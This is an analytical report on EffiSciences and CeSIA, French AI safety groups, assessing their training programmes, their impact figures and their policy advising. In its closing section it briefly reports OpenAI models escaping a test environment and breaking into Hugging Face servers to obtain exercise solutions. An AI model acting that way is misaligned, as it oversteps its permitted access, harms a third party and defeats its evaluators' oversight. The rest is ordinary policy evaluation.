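CeSIA's *IMPACT* puts the number of "students directly reached" at more than 1,000. A few months earlier, the authors had told donors that over 400 students had used the book in six months. CeSIA broke down both figures by programme:

| Programme | Early 2025 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ML4Good | 250 | 250 |
| ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay | about 100 | about 100 |
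| AI Safety Collab | about 80 | 300+ |
| University of British Columbia | 30–50 | 30–50 |
| Sum of these programmes | 460–480 | about 700 |
| CeSIA's published total | 400+ | 1,000+ |

Most of these are annual figures, so the first total should not have been presented as the result of six months. The second total is about 300 more than the sum of the programmes. It would make sense as a count over several years, but CeSIA does not say what period it covers.

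Nearly all the growth came from AI Safety Collab, a programme in which local groups run the same eight-week introductory course, with an optional four-week project. One of its cohorts had 236 participants from more than 30 countries. The ML4Good figure is also credible, since twelve camps of 20 people would make 240. Some people are probably counted twice, because ML4Good prefers applicants who have already taken an introductory course.

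The figures are for people in programmes that use the Atlas, some of whom will have read only part of it. Participants in the Singapore bootcamp, for instance, had to read three chapters. CeSIA's figure of 7,300 independent readers a year is a projection from website traffic.

CeSIA also overstates how many universities teach from the book. CeSIA's *AI Safety ATLAS* lists both ENS and British Columbia as including it in formal curricula. But a campus AI safety group runs the British Columbia course, and CeSIA itself lists one edition as a seven-week reading group. The two French schools are therefore the only clear examples of accredited teaching.

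### The shorter events

Most of EffiSciences' other events date from its first 18 months, when it tried many formats to see which ones worked.

The training day compressed the Turing Seminar into one day of talks and exercises, with less technical detail. EffiSciences held three training days for 45 students in total, and each day cost about €100, all of it for food. Dana and colleagues liked the format because it was cheap and helped them find good candidates for the bootcamps, and they planned to hold training days regularly. CeSIA used an even shorter version at Sorbonne University in October 2024, where three Atlas authors covered risks, solutions and governance in one morning.

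The two educational hackathons were far more expensive. EffiSciences organised the first in October 2022 with 42 AI, a student group at a Paris coding school. About 150 students worked on robustness under distribution shift, or keeping a model reliable on data unlike its training data. AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Stuart Armstrong gave talks. The second was a two-month remote event on the same topic, held with the Collège de France, and it served as an assignment in an AI course.

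Dana and colleagues put the cost of the hackathon at about €12,000 and thought the results did not justify the money or the time. Excluding the organisers' labour, that is roughly €80 per student, compared with about €7 at a training day. Participants also spent their time programming in PyTorch when they could have been discussing the risks. The founders said they would hold a "thinkathon" if they did it again, and they made new hackathons a low priority.

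EffiSciences was much happier with the hackathons of Apart Research, which runs short research competitions in many places at once. EffiSciences hosted four, two on interpretability, one on verification and one on governance. Apart paid for the food, so EffiSciences only had to book a university room. Its teams won three prizes, including first place in one of the interpretability events, but by June 2023 none had finished and published its work. Most participants already knew the subject, and the hackathons let them start doing research in two days.

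Talks reached about 250 students, and about ten of them were still in contact with EffiSciences in mid-2023. The founders decided that a lecture gives students too little feedback and that getting them involved takes one-to-one conversation. Talks for senior researchers, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had a different purpose and led to some collaborations.

The Lovelace groups were the study groups that failed after the early bootcamps. The organisers had hoped members would hold each other to their plans and need less mentoring. Members could ask for help but never did.

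Weekly meetings were simpler and worked better. In spring 2023 the group began meeting at ENS Ulm every Friday for a talk and a discussion, and people stayed afterwards to work side by side. Attendance grew from a couple of people to about 15 in two months. In late 2024 CeSIA was still holding about one small event a week, at ENS or online.

### Few recruits, more credibility

Dana and colleagues concluded that the Turing Seminar "hasn't been a very efficient way of engaging people". Of the first 40 students, five wanted to develop their skills further and two were going to teach the course the following year. The founders partly blamed the lack of AI safety internships in France. They still valued the seminar because it gave them credibility and a working relationship with the universities.

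They also said that the hackathons and talks had recruited few people but made EffiSciences better known. An organisation can say this about almost any disappointing event, but for the seminar there is some supporting evidence from the schools, which kept the course and saw more students enrol. ENS Paris-Saclay also worked with CeSIA on a free online course, still unfinished in late 2024. This may have become BrevetAI, an introduction to AI that opened to the public in September 2026, although Université Paris-Saclay's *BrevetAI.fr* (2026) credits the programme to teams at ENS Paris-Saclay.

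The founders also used the course as a credential outside the university. In 2023 they argued that they were well placed to speak to the French media because nobody else in the country had taught academic courses on these risks. It is hard to know whether this argument persuaded journalists or officials, because they had other reasons to listen after the release of ChatGPT.

Their verdict on recruitment may be too harsh. They reached it within a year of the first classes, when most of the students had not yet started a doctorate or a research job. They also could not yet consider the effect of the textbook, which started as notes for the seminar and now has students mostly outside France.

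## How many safety researchers these programmes produced

EffiSciences and CeSIA have published several counts of the people they moved towards AI safety, but none is a count of researchers. The most detailed dates from June 2023, when the teaching was about a year old. Dana and colleagues reported that they had reached 700 students, 30 of whom were "already orienting their careers" towards safety research or field-building. They also counted 43 "highly engaged" people, who together did the work of 23 full-time staff.

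By a cautious estimate, the first two bootcamps added the equivalent of two to seven people working full-time, and part of that time went to study or policy work. Later claims are much larger, but they cover many countries and have no stated method.

### What the 2023 count included

"Reached" means little more than attended, so a student who sat through one talk counts the same as one who spent ten days at a bootcamp. The events that Dana and colleagues list had about 540 places in total, including 250 at talks and 150 at hackathons. Some students attended more than one event, and the rest of the 700 presumably came from Apart Research's hackathons and smaller events.

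The 30 people "orienting their careers" did not necessarily have jobs in the field. The category also includes field-building, so a student who planned to organise events or teach the next year's course could qualify.

People counted as "highly engaged" if they were convinced by the problem and working on it in some way. Dana and colleagues' examples are self-study, blogging, helping to teach courses, internships, policy work and attending MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established safety researchers. Only the internships and MATS are likely to involve much research, and the founders did not say how many of the 43 were doing either.

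The 43 also include some of the organisers. In a footnote, Dana, Ségerie and Berthet explain that creating the AI unit allowed its founders to work on AI safety, and that they counted the work the founders would not have done otherwise. Including this work is reasonable for measuring how much EffiSciences added to the field, but not for measuring how well the teaching worked. It could also add a lot to the total. Dana and colleagues credit 16 highly involved people to the bootcamps and 3 to the educational hackathons, which leaves 24 for everything else, including the founding of the unit. There were also about 24 staff and volunteers in total.

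*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents worldwide in 2022, 300 of them in technical research. EffiSciences' 23 would have been nearly 6% of the total. This comparison overstates EffiSciences' share, because the worldwide estimate is based on organisations working in the field, while EffiSciences also counted people who were studying or writing blog posts.

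### From 36 participants to 7.4 full-time equivalents

Dana and colleagues compared their activities using a measure they called the "counterfactual full-time equivalent". It is their estimate of how much extra full-time work in AI safety people would do in the coming months because of a programme.

As an invented example, suppose a student spends half of each week on AI safety after a bootcamp, and the organisers think there was a 60% chance that the student would have done so anyway. The student then counts as 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2 of a full-time equivalent. Dana and colleagues gave their results without the individual judgements behind them, so outsiders can't check how much they reduced the total for work that would have happened anyway.

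The two French bootcamps had 36 participants, of whom 16 became highly involved. The founders estimated their additional work at 7.4 full-time equivalents, which is a little under half of one for each involved person, or about one for every five participants. Dana and colleagues also describe this as 3.7 "new full-time persons" per camp, which is misleading because 7.4 full-time equivalents could also be about fifteen people working half-time.

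At €900 per participant, the two camps cost about €32,400, or roughly €2,000 for each highly involved person and €4,400 for each full-time equivalent. These figures depend heavily on how many people would have entered the field anyway, which the founders had to judge themselves, and on how many stayed in it, which it was too early to know in June 2023. The table shows how the figures change if the founders' estimate was too high, using both the 2023 cost and the €1,500 per participant that an average camp cost in 2025.

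| Assumption | Full-time equivalents | Participants needed for one | Cost of one at €900 each | Cost of one at €1,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EffiSciences' estimate | 7.4 | 5 | €4,400 | €7,300 |
| Half would have entered anyway, or half later left | 3.7 | 10 | €8,800 | €14,600 |
| Both | 1.85 | 19 | €17,500 | €29,200 |

Even the highest of these costs is below the average of about $35,000 that CeSIA budgeted for a full-time post in 2024. Under any of these assumptions, the camps therefore look cheap if the people they recruit stay for at least a year, but they also appear to have added few people.

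The estimate may also have been too low. It left out the camp in Lausanne, which alumni of the first French camp had organised. It also missed anyone who entered the field later, for example after finishing a degree.

### Which events recruited the most people

Dana and colleagues reported different outcomes for different activities, so the comparison below is rough. The costs leave out most of the organisers' labour.

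| Activity | Participants | Outcome by June 2023 | Share of participants | Cost per person counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bootcamps | 36 | 16 highly involved | 44% | about €2,000 |
| Turing Seminar | 40 | 5 wanted to learn more, 2 would teach | 13–18% | not given |
| Two educational hackathons | 150 | 3 highly involved | 2% | about €4,000 |
| Talks | 250 | about 10 still in contact | 4% | not given |
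| Three training days | 45 | none reported | – | – |
| Four study groups | 20 | none reported | – | – |

A bootcamp participant was 22 times as likely as a hackathon participant to become highly involved. But the bootcamps recruited only about twice as many people per euro, because a hackathon place cost less than a tenth as much.

The bootcamps also had two advantages unrelated to their teaching. They chose people for their motivation, whereas the seminar took students who needed credits. They also drew on the other events, since the founders used training days to find good candidates. A student who attended a talk, a training day and then a bootcamp would probably appear as a success of the bootcamp. If EffiSciences had dropped the cheaper events, its camps might have had weaker applicants.

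The gap is wide enough that the bootcamps were probably still the best format. Oliveira told Gaspar that the bootcamps were the most cost-effective way to get people to commit to AI safety full-time, though Oliveira was not there for the early experiments.

### From 30 people to "hundreds"

In 2024 the founders of CeSIA told donors on Manifund that they had reached more than 1,000 students and steered more than 30 people towards careers in AI safety. The first figure had risen by at least 300 in a year, but the second had hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that nobody had updated the second figure, since the page refers readers to the 2023 post for details.

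By 2026 the claim was much larger. Segerie writes that "hundreds of professionals" have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good. He also writes that other organisers have repeated the bootcamp more than 20 times and that 98% of participants recommend it.

Twenty to thirty camps of 20 people would have 400 to 600 alumni. For the bootcamps alone to account for "hundreds", at least 200 alumni, or between a third and a half, would need careers in AI safety. The 2023 rate for highly involved people was 44%, so the claim is possible if "careers" is defined as loosely as "highly involved" was. At the 2023 rate for full-time equivalents, the camps would have added the work of about 80 to 120 full-time people worldwide, or half that if the founders were too optimistic. The university course and CeSIA's other activities could bring in more people, but Segerie does not say how many.

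The 98% measures satisfaction, and someone can recommend a free course without changing jobs. Segerie also doesn't say how many people answered or what share of participants they were.

ML4Good probably has better data from its surveys after each camp, which Oliveira told Gaspar were important for measuring impact. However, it does not appear to have published the results or response rates. CeSIA promised at its launch to write articles on how it thinks about counterfactuals and evaluates its projects quantitatively, but it does not refer to any such method in its later claims about careers.

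Other AI safety talent programmes also publish little evidence of their results. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit by an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, covers 17 programmes but not ML4Good. None of the 17 had published a comparison with people who did not take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one gave a full cost per outcome.

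As a cheap remedy, the audit proposes comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed out. Evaluators could check LinkedIn 18 months later to see how many in each group work full-time on AI safety. Most programmes are too small to do this alone, but ML4Good may be an exception. It interviews about 40 people for each camp and accepts 20, so twelve camps a year would give it about 240 people in each group. It would need a lawful basis for using old applications this way, such as the applicants' consent. It would also have to compare only the closest cases, because it selects people for their plans to enter the field.

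### What similar programmes found

BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, has a more complete count. Its staff looked up all 342 participants in its 2022 course online and sent them a survey in January 2024. *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* estimates that 18 participants were working on AI safety when they were accepted and that 123 were doing so roughly full-time by the time of the study. The increase of 105 is about 31% of the participants.

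EffiSciences' own estimate looks fairly modest by comparison, since 7.4 full-time equivalents from 36 people is 21%. But BlueDot measured a change over time, which includes everyone who would have entered the field without the course. The audit quotes Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's safety courses, as writing that people take such a course because they are already interested, "so you'll never know the counterfactual".

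MATS is more selective than ML4Good and comes later in a career. According to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for about 120 places in its summer 2026 cohort. It therefore accepted about one applicant in 18, compared with about one in seven at ML4Good. In its 2025 alumni survey, at least 83% of respondents from each cohort reported working for an AI safety organisation. The share of respondents who had published since the programme ranged from a third to all of them, depending on the cohort.

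MATS warns that the 123 respondents were mostly its engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound. Christopher Clay reached a similar figure from outside MATS in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*. Clay collected 647 alumni profiles from nine advanced fellowships, including MATS, and found that around 80% were still in AI safety. Clay judged who was still in the field quickly and without a formal definition, and the data include only people who mention a fellowship on LinkedIn.

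These rates are a poor guide to what ML4Good achieves. MATS alumni most often credited the programme with better research skills, a stronger CV, professional connections and a reference from a mentor. ML4Good participants can make connections in eight days, but they get little research experience and no supervisor who can vouch for months of work.

Selection is a problem even for MATS. According to the audit, 30% of its alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and such people might well have become researchers anyway. All ML4Good participants attend without a stipend, although giving up eight days is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up several months.

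Ryan Kidd of MATS, who also funded the first stage of CeSIA's textbook, replied to the audit that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field sooner. In an earlier survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. EffiSciences' founders stressed "kickstarting", which is a similar idea. Getting someone started a year earlier is valuable if time is short, but it adds one year of work to the field, so counting that person as a whole new researcher overstates the programme's effect.

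### Where the named people went

People who helped found EffiSciences, rather than students it recruited, started the best-known organisations connected with it. EffiSciences' co-founder Siméon Campos founded and directs SaferAI, according to Manifund. Tom David is co-founder and chief executive of the GPAI Policy Lab, a French organisation that works on international cooperation over the control of general-purpose AI. He also had a "pivotal role" in founding EffiSciences, according to the European Commission's *Tom David*. Working at EffiSciences may still have helped both men enter the field.

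PRISM Eval, a Paris start-up that tests AI models for safety problems, has a similar link. David co-founded it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Tom David*, and had also been a research scholar at MATS. Another co-founder, Nicolas Miailhe, had worked on AI governance since 2011 and had run The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, until December 2023, according to MATS's *Nico Miailhe*.

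It is less clear whether the third, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, came through these programmes. Feuillade-Montixi studied at 42, the Paris coding school whose AI student group organised the October 2022 hackathon with EffiSciences, and then joined the winter 2022–23 cohort of MATS. In MATS's *Quentin Feuillade-Montixi*, the founder calls MATS life-changing and describes a new company based at Seldon Lab, which is also on Segerie's list of places where ML4Good alumni work. Feuillade-Montixi may therefore have attended a camp or the hackathon, but neither biography mentions one. PRISM Eval is clearly linked to EffiSciences through David, but there is no documented link through EffiSciences's training.

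The organisations usually describe their trainees by employer. Segerie names the EU AI Office, LawZero (computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's AI safety non-profit), Mistral, MATS, the GPAI Policy Lab and Seldon Lab. ML4Good (2026) lists the UK AI Safety Institute, the European Commission, MATS, CeSIA, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, and an earlier call by ML4Good includes the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The lists give no names, job titles or totals, so they would be accurate even if only one trainee had worked at each employer.

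They also mix different kinds of work. Jobs at the AI Office and elsewhere in the Commission are mostly in policy and enforcement. LawZero and the UK institute do technical research, but both are outside France. Mistral is a French AI developer, and an employee there may not work on safety. MATS has faced the same ambiguity, and *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports separately on three alumni who said they were working to make AI more capable.

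Three of the employers, CeSIA, SaferAI and the GPAI Policy Lab, have founders who came from EffiSciences. The group therefore created some of the jobs its trainees took, which is a real contribution in a country that had few. But founding SaferAI and placing alumni there are partly the same achievement.

Jeanne Salle's career comes closest to the one EffiSciences had in mind. Salle discovered AI safety during a master's degree, volunteered at CeSIA, taught the course at ENS Ulm and contributed to the textbook, then went on to MATS and a doctorate on AI safety in Tübingen, Germany. Salle is clearly a researcher, but does not say whether an EffiSciences event provided the first contact with the subject. CeSIA and MATS could also each count Salle as a success, so totals from different programmes can easily overlap.

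The 2023 count of alumni is the only one that comes close to describing France, because the camps have since become more international. That year, Dana and colleagues were opening the next French camps to candidates from abroad. ML4Good now runs camps on several continents, and those in France also attract people from other countries. For example, an Indian professional living in Germany wrote *Experience report* about attending a governance camp in Lyon.

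### The missing internships

Salle's move abroad is consistent with the shortage of AI safety internships in France that the founders had noticed by 2023. Some students who could not find one presumably interned in another area of machine learning, where they would gain supervisors, references and a likely doctoral topic.

The shortage affects every estimate of what the programmes produced. If there are ten places and thirty good candidates, training ten more people mainly changes who gets the places. The audit makes the same point about jobs. A placement adds someone to the field only if that person would not have got there otherwise and the employer would not have found an equally good candidate.

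In late 2023, EffiSciences told donors on Manifund that it wanted to offer research positions in-house or with ENS. CeSIA set aside $50,000 in its first budget for research grants and internships, less than the cost of one and a half of its salaried posts. The safety laboratory that the founders had hoped to open at a leading Paris university does not appear among CeSIA's later activities.

There are now many more fellowship places outside France. MATS supported 58 people in its winter 2022–23 cohort and about twice as many in summer 2026. The audit cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. If this is roughly right, the shortage has shifted to later career stages. Żurek finds that the field now lacks senior mentors, experienced managers and grant-makers more than junior researchers. Clay's data support this,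 since 11% of the fellows went on to another fellowship.

These changes help French students who are willing to leave, while those who want to stay have gained less, mostly outside academic research. SaferAI, the GPAI Policy Lab, PRISM Eval and CeSIA offer jobs that hardly existed in 2022, but these organisations are small and work largely on policy, risk management and testing. CeSIA's vacancies in spring 2026 were open to people across Europe. Applicants could work remotely and did not need to speak French, according to CeSIA's *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment* (2026).

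## Advising French and European officials

By early 2026 CeSIA's small team was trying to influence the French government, the European Commission and several international bodies. It hosted events, answered official consultations, wrote reports with better-known partners and sought places on expert groups. CeSIA's own accounts describe this work in some detail but contain much less evidence of results, partly because officials rarely say whose advice they followed.

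### Getting into the room

CeSIA runs the Turing Dialogues, a series of round tables on future problems in AI. According to CeSIA, participants by late 2024 included the OECD, Mistral AI, the software non-profit Mozilla and the Montreal AI research institute Mila. France's data-protection authority (CNIL), cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) and national metrology and testing laboratory (LNE) also took part. CeSIA scheduled more sessions for January and February 2025 as an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit.

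The clearest result was further access to these organisations, many of which let CeSIA present AI risks at their headquarters. CeSIA does not name any decision that changed as a result. The round tables must have cost little, since CeSIA's first budget left at most $24,000 for programmes other than research grants and internships.

In its briefings, CeSIA prefers to show failures that researchers have demonstrated and avoids theoretical ideas such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could pursue almost any goal. This makes sense with officials, who can check a documented failure themselves. But in 2024 there was little direct evidence for the risks that worry CeSIA most, such as loss of human control. CeSIA supports its advice with its own research on safeguards, the filters and monitors that companies put around their models. This research provides evidence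 that safeguards often fail in situations nobody anticipated.

CeSIA's policy reports usually have outside co-authors. Segerie lists a 2025 blueprint for developing advanced AI multinationally, which CeSIA published with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and whose authors include Yoshua Bengio. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al.) has 30 authors, and the second listed is CeSIA's Charles Martinet, who also had a post at Oxford. Such partners give a small organisation more authority, but readers can't tell which ideas in a 30-author paper came from CeSIA.

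Segerie calls himself an "OECD AI Expert". The OECD's undated profile, *Charbel-Raphael Segerie*, lists him as an observer for civil society in its network of AI experts, which sounds like a lesser role. CeSIA also worked with the OECD on quantitative risk thresholds, which are numerical limits on acceptable risk. The OECD has published CeSIA's articles on its policy blog, though it says that articles there do not necessarily reflect its views. It has also included CeSIA's safeguards benchmark in a catalogue of tools.

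### The national institute

In late 2024 CeSIA said it was advising the government on a national body for evaluating AI. It had close links with LNE, which it expected to set up this body. The result was INESIA, the national institute for evaluating and securing AI, inaugurated on 31 January 2025 according to LNE (2025).

The government formed INESIA as a network of existing bodies, without creating a new legal structure. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) names ANSSI, LNE, the computer science institute Inria and PEReN, a state centre of expertise on digital regulation, as members.

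Two of INESIA's four members, ANSSI and LNE, had attended CeSIA's round tables, so CeSIA knew some of the people involved. But CeSIA does not say what it recommended, so it is impossible to compare its advice with the result. The government also had other reasons to act. It presented INESIA as following the Seoul Declaration, an international statement on safe AI that France had adopted in May 2024, and as a way to join the international network of AI safety institutes. So France would probably have created something similar without CeSIA.

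The government has treated INESIA largely as a national security matter. At a 2026 hearing recorded by the Assemblée nationale, INESIA's first roadmap appeared alongside space and cybersecurity strategies in a list of work by the government's defence and security secretariat.

Public funding for the subject has since grown. In October 2026, Inria launched a research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). Its €13.5 million budget is roughly 40 times CeSIA's first annual budget. Public researchers can now do much of this technical work, so CeSIA may find it harder to offer officials something they lack.

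### Eleven citations and a summit about acceleration

Before the February 2025 summit in Paris, the organisers consulted more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts. The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* describes the process. The Future Society, Miailhe's former organisation, led the expert consultation. CeSIA submitted a contribution and says the final report cited it 11 times.

Eleven citations suggest that the contribution was useful to the report. It is hard to say more without knowing how often the report cites others, or whether it cites CeSIA for proposals or for background facts. The Future Society was also a receptive reader, since it works on many of the same problems.

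The consultation produced priorities close to CeSIA's. Experts wanted international scientific cooperation on AI risks, a public report card on companies' commitments and clear thresholds for oversight. Overall, participants favoured using AI where it had proved useful rather than deploying it widely.

*France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the summit as a shift from the exclusive focus on safety at the earlier British and Korean summits to a focus on adoption, with President Emmanuel Macron stressing optimism and opportunity. "Europe will accelerate, France will accelerate," Macron said in Paris. The summit statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, opens with the public interest, digital divides and the UN's development goals.

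*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British security think tank RUSI, calls this shift an "unexpected turn" after two meetings that had tried to build scientific agreement on the risks of the most advanced AI. The *AI Action Summit report* from AI for Good, a UN platform that promotes uses of AI, is more favourable, describing the French approach to security as pragmatic, with "tools not rules", and Bengio's long report on AI safety as somewhat out of step with it. The citations had led to little for CeSIA, which later wrote that the summit brought no significant progress on international coordination over risks.

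CeSIA also co-organised a safety symposium in Paris with talks by Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dan Nechita, who had helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament. Segerie lists it under the February 2025 summit, but CeSIA had already described it as a past event in its launch announcement. The panellists were all interested in red lines for AI, which is useful evidence of what CeSIA's allies wanted, but the organisers had chosen speakers likely to take the risks seriously. Segerie also mentions an official side event at the summit with the UN and two research organisations, GovAI and METR.

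### The Senate and the G7

Segerie says he has spoken twice about AI risks and governance at the Palais du Luxembourg, the seat of the French Senate, including once in front of the minister for AI. He does not give dates or name a committee. Senators also host conferences in the building, so these talks may not have been formal hearings.

In May 2025 the French Senate's European affairs committee adopted the *Political Opinion on the General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025). CeSIA was trying to influence this European code. The opinion's preamble cites the EU's copyright directive, which suggests that the senators were interested in authors' rights as well as, or perhaps more than, catastrophic risks.

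France's presidency of the G7, which began in January 2026, gave CeSIA another opportunity to advise officials. Segerie lists "G7 influence" among the work of CeSIA's French team, but doesn't say what the team submitted or to whom. Early in its presidency, France announced that it wanted to work towards an international consensus on AI safety. CeSIA welcomed this aim in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, a newsletter from early 2026, and contrasted it with the US government's "total" rejection of global AI governance. In the spring, CeSIA urged France to use the digital ministers' meeting in Paris on 29 May.

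The ministers were supposed to prepare material for the leaders' summit in Évian from 15 to 17 June, according to the French Ministry of the Economy's *Présidence française du G7* (2026). At Évian, the leaders held a formal session with AI executives. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, called it highly significant and only the second time that G7 leaders had met business representatives in this way. *Évian 2026* (2026), a July assessment by the think tank Policy Center for the New South, argues that the summit mattered less for its agreements than for whom it included. The session gave AI companies direct access to heads of government, while CeSIA's work that year had still not led to binding international rules.

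### The delay to the AI Act

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act through the "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. The member states adopted their negotiating position on 13 March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Negotiators agreed on a text on 7 May.

The main change concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software for sorting job applications. ActuIA's *Ethics, Trust & Regulation* reports that companies now have until December 2027 to meet the obligations for these systems. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, published before the package passed, says that France backed the package and that the delay was nearly two years. However, the delay is 16 months for systems like recruitment tools, whose original deadline was August 2026.

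CeSIA presented the delay as an example of the gap between political decisions and public opinion, citing a poll it had commissioned. But the delay had little effect on its main work, which is mostly about general-purpose models. A different part of the Act covers those models. Its rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

France did not support loosening every rule. Stieffatre's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI* lists it among the countries that wanted companies to keep the main responsibility for AI literacy, meaning that people who work with AI understand it well enough.

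French organisations disagreed about the package. France Digitale, which represents start-ups, said it would generally benefit young companies and welcomed lighter requirements for smaller firms. The think tank Renaissance Numérique (2026) advised against slowing the regulation of high-risk systems and warned that badly designed simplification could become deregulation. Amnesty International and eight other groups asked lawmakers to reject the deal because it weakened protections for fundamental rights. CeSIA therefore had allies on this issue who mostly worried about present harms.

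### Verbatim in the Code of Practice?

The Code of Practice sets out how providers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the AI Act. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to it. Khayat (2026), in *AI Act*, calls its publication controversial and dates the final version to 10 July 2025.

Segerie writes that CeSIA contributed to all three rounds of drafting and that its recommendations were "included verbatim in the final draft". If true, this would be the strongest evidence that CeSIA has shaped a public rule. He does not identify the recommendations or the passages, so readers cannot check the claim by comparing the texts.

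A proper test would need CeSIA's dated submissions and the drafts from before and after them. A matching sentence that appeared only after CeSIA had sent it would be good evidence, but with so many participants, several groups might have proposed the same wording. It is also unclear what Segerie means by "final draft". If he means the third draft, the drafters had a few more months to change or remove the passage before publishing the Code.

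EffiSciences' co-founder Siméon Campos makes a more cautious claim for SaferAI. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) says that SaferAI had published a framework combining the practices of leading AI companies with risk management, and that the Code had since largely improved on it. He does not claim that SaferAI wrote the Code.

CeSIA can show that it took part and was later chosen for related work. EU officials therefore probably considered the team competent, but this is not much evidence of whether the Code would have been different without it.

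### Paid work for the AI Office

In May 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth €9 million in total to help its AI Office assess serious risks from general-purpose AI. According to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025), it divided the work into six lots. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* lists the first five subjects:

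- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- wider risks to society, such as the erosion of democracy

The sixth lot covers tests of AI agents working on long, open-ended tasks. For each of the first five, contractors model the risks, develop evaluation tools, support audits and keep the analysis up to date.

CeSIA is in the consortium working on harmful manipulation from 2026 to 2028, with Apart Research, EquiStamp and Transluce, an American non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems. Segerie says the focus is risk modelling, which means working out how a model could manipulate people, how likely this is and how much harm it could do. He calls himself an "official evaluator" for the Code of Practice. This slightly overstates the role, because the tender was for technical assistance to the AI Office,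 which keeps the power to enforce the rules.

The value of the contract is not public. If the six lots were equal, each would be worth €1.5 million, and four organisations would share this one. A quarter of that would still exceed CeSIA's first annual budget.

Two of the partners, Apart Research and EquiStamp, have also worked with EffiSciences or ML4Good. SaferAI, a second organisation with roots in EffiSciences, also won work. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* lists it as a partner on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, along with SecureBio, which assesses biological threats.

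Large consultancies hold other lots. Technopolis Group announces in *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* that it was selected for the lot on risks to society. Woollacott (2026), in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, reports that Capgemini, a French technology consultancy, leads the work on cyber risks, and that the programme could result in mandatory technical audits before companies deploy highly capable models in the EU.

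#### Can an advocate also be an evaluator?

The contract is in tension with CeSIA's campaigning. CeSIA argues for stricter enforcement of the AI Act, which would mean more work for organisations that assess AI risks. Its risk models could also make manipulation look more dangerous than it is, which would help its cause and its chances of winning another contract.

The opposite danger is that CeSIA will hold back from criticising a client, but it has not held back so far. On 9 July 2026, CeSIA, six other European organisations, Bengio, Russell and Brando Benifei sent the Commission's president an open letter asking the Commission to apply the rules for general-purpose AI diligently. Benifei was one of the two members of the European Parliament who had led work on the AI Act. That spring, CeSIA had also criticised the Commission for imposing slow and weak penalties on digital platforms.

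CeSIA has been less careful about disclosure. In *Attachez vos ceintures*, its July newsletter about the letter, CeSIA asked whether the Commission would use its new powers, which include having models evaluated. CeSIA did not mention there that it had a contract to support this kind of work. Segerie lists the contract openly on his CV, but CeSIA should have told the newsletter's readers about it.

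CeSIA also works closely with companies that the AI Office supervises. In March 2026 it co-organised a workshop in London where staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers compared their risk thresholds. Contacts like these help evaluators understand the models but make it harder for them to be independent.

None of this makes the contract improper. People who know enough to assess these risks often have strong opinions about them, and consultancies have their own commercial interests. The regulator also pays for the work, which avoids the problem CeSIA saw in the credit-rating agencies before 2008. The best protection would be for the consortium to publish its methods, so that outsiders could check whether its risk models depend on CeSIA's political views.

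### French objections and CeSIA's replies

When the French government created INESIA, the economy ministry said that supporting innovation also requires anticipating risks. It wanted tools to make AI secure enough for medicine, education, industry and information. This approach emphasizes reliable products in ordinary use and treats safety as a condition for wider adoption. A government with limited staff has good reason to start with systems that hospitals and schools are already buying.

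French AI companies had a related objection. During the negotiations on the AI Act in 2023, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate products and largely leave the underlying models alone, since the danger depends on what people use them for. This would also have spared Mistral many obligations, but that alone does not refute the argument. The best evidence against it came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the solutions to the exercises OpenAI was testing them on. Rules that covered only finished products would not have applied, because this happened during internal tests.

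The computer scientist Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought worries about losing control of AI were far too early. In 2024 he compared them to urgently demanding, in 1925, ways to control airliners that carry hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that engineers can't make a machine safe before they know how it will work. This objection is much weaker now that AI agents can do long tasks on their own and have broken out of tests.

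CeSIA also uses aviation as a model, but draws the opposite conclusion. Its July newsletter described the European standard for large aircraft, which requires any failure that could destroy the plane to have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The regulator checks this itself, whereas AI developers assess their own models against thresholds they set. According to CeSIA, aviation developed because of its safety standards, and AI could do the same.

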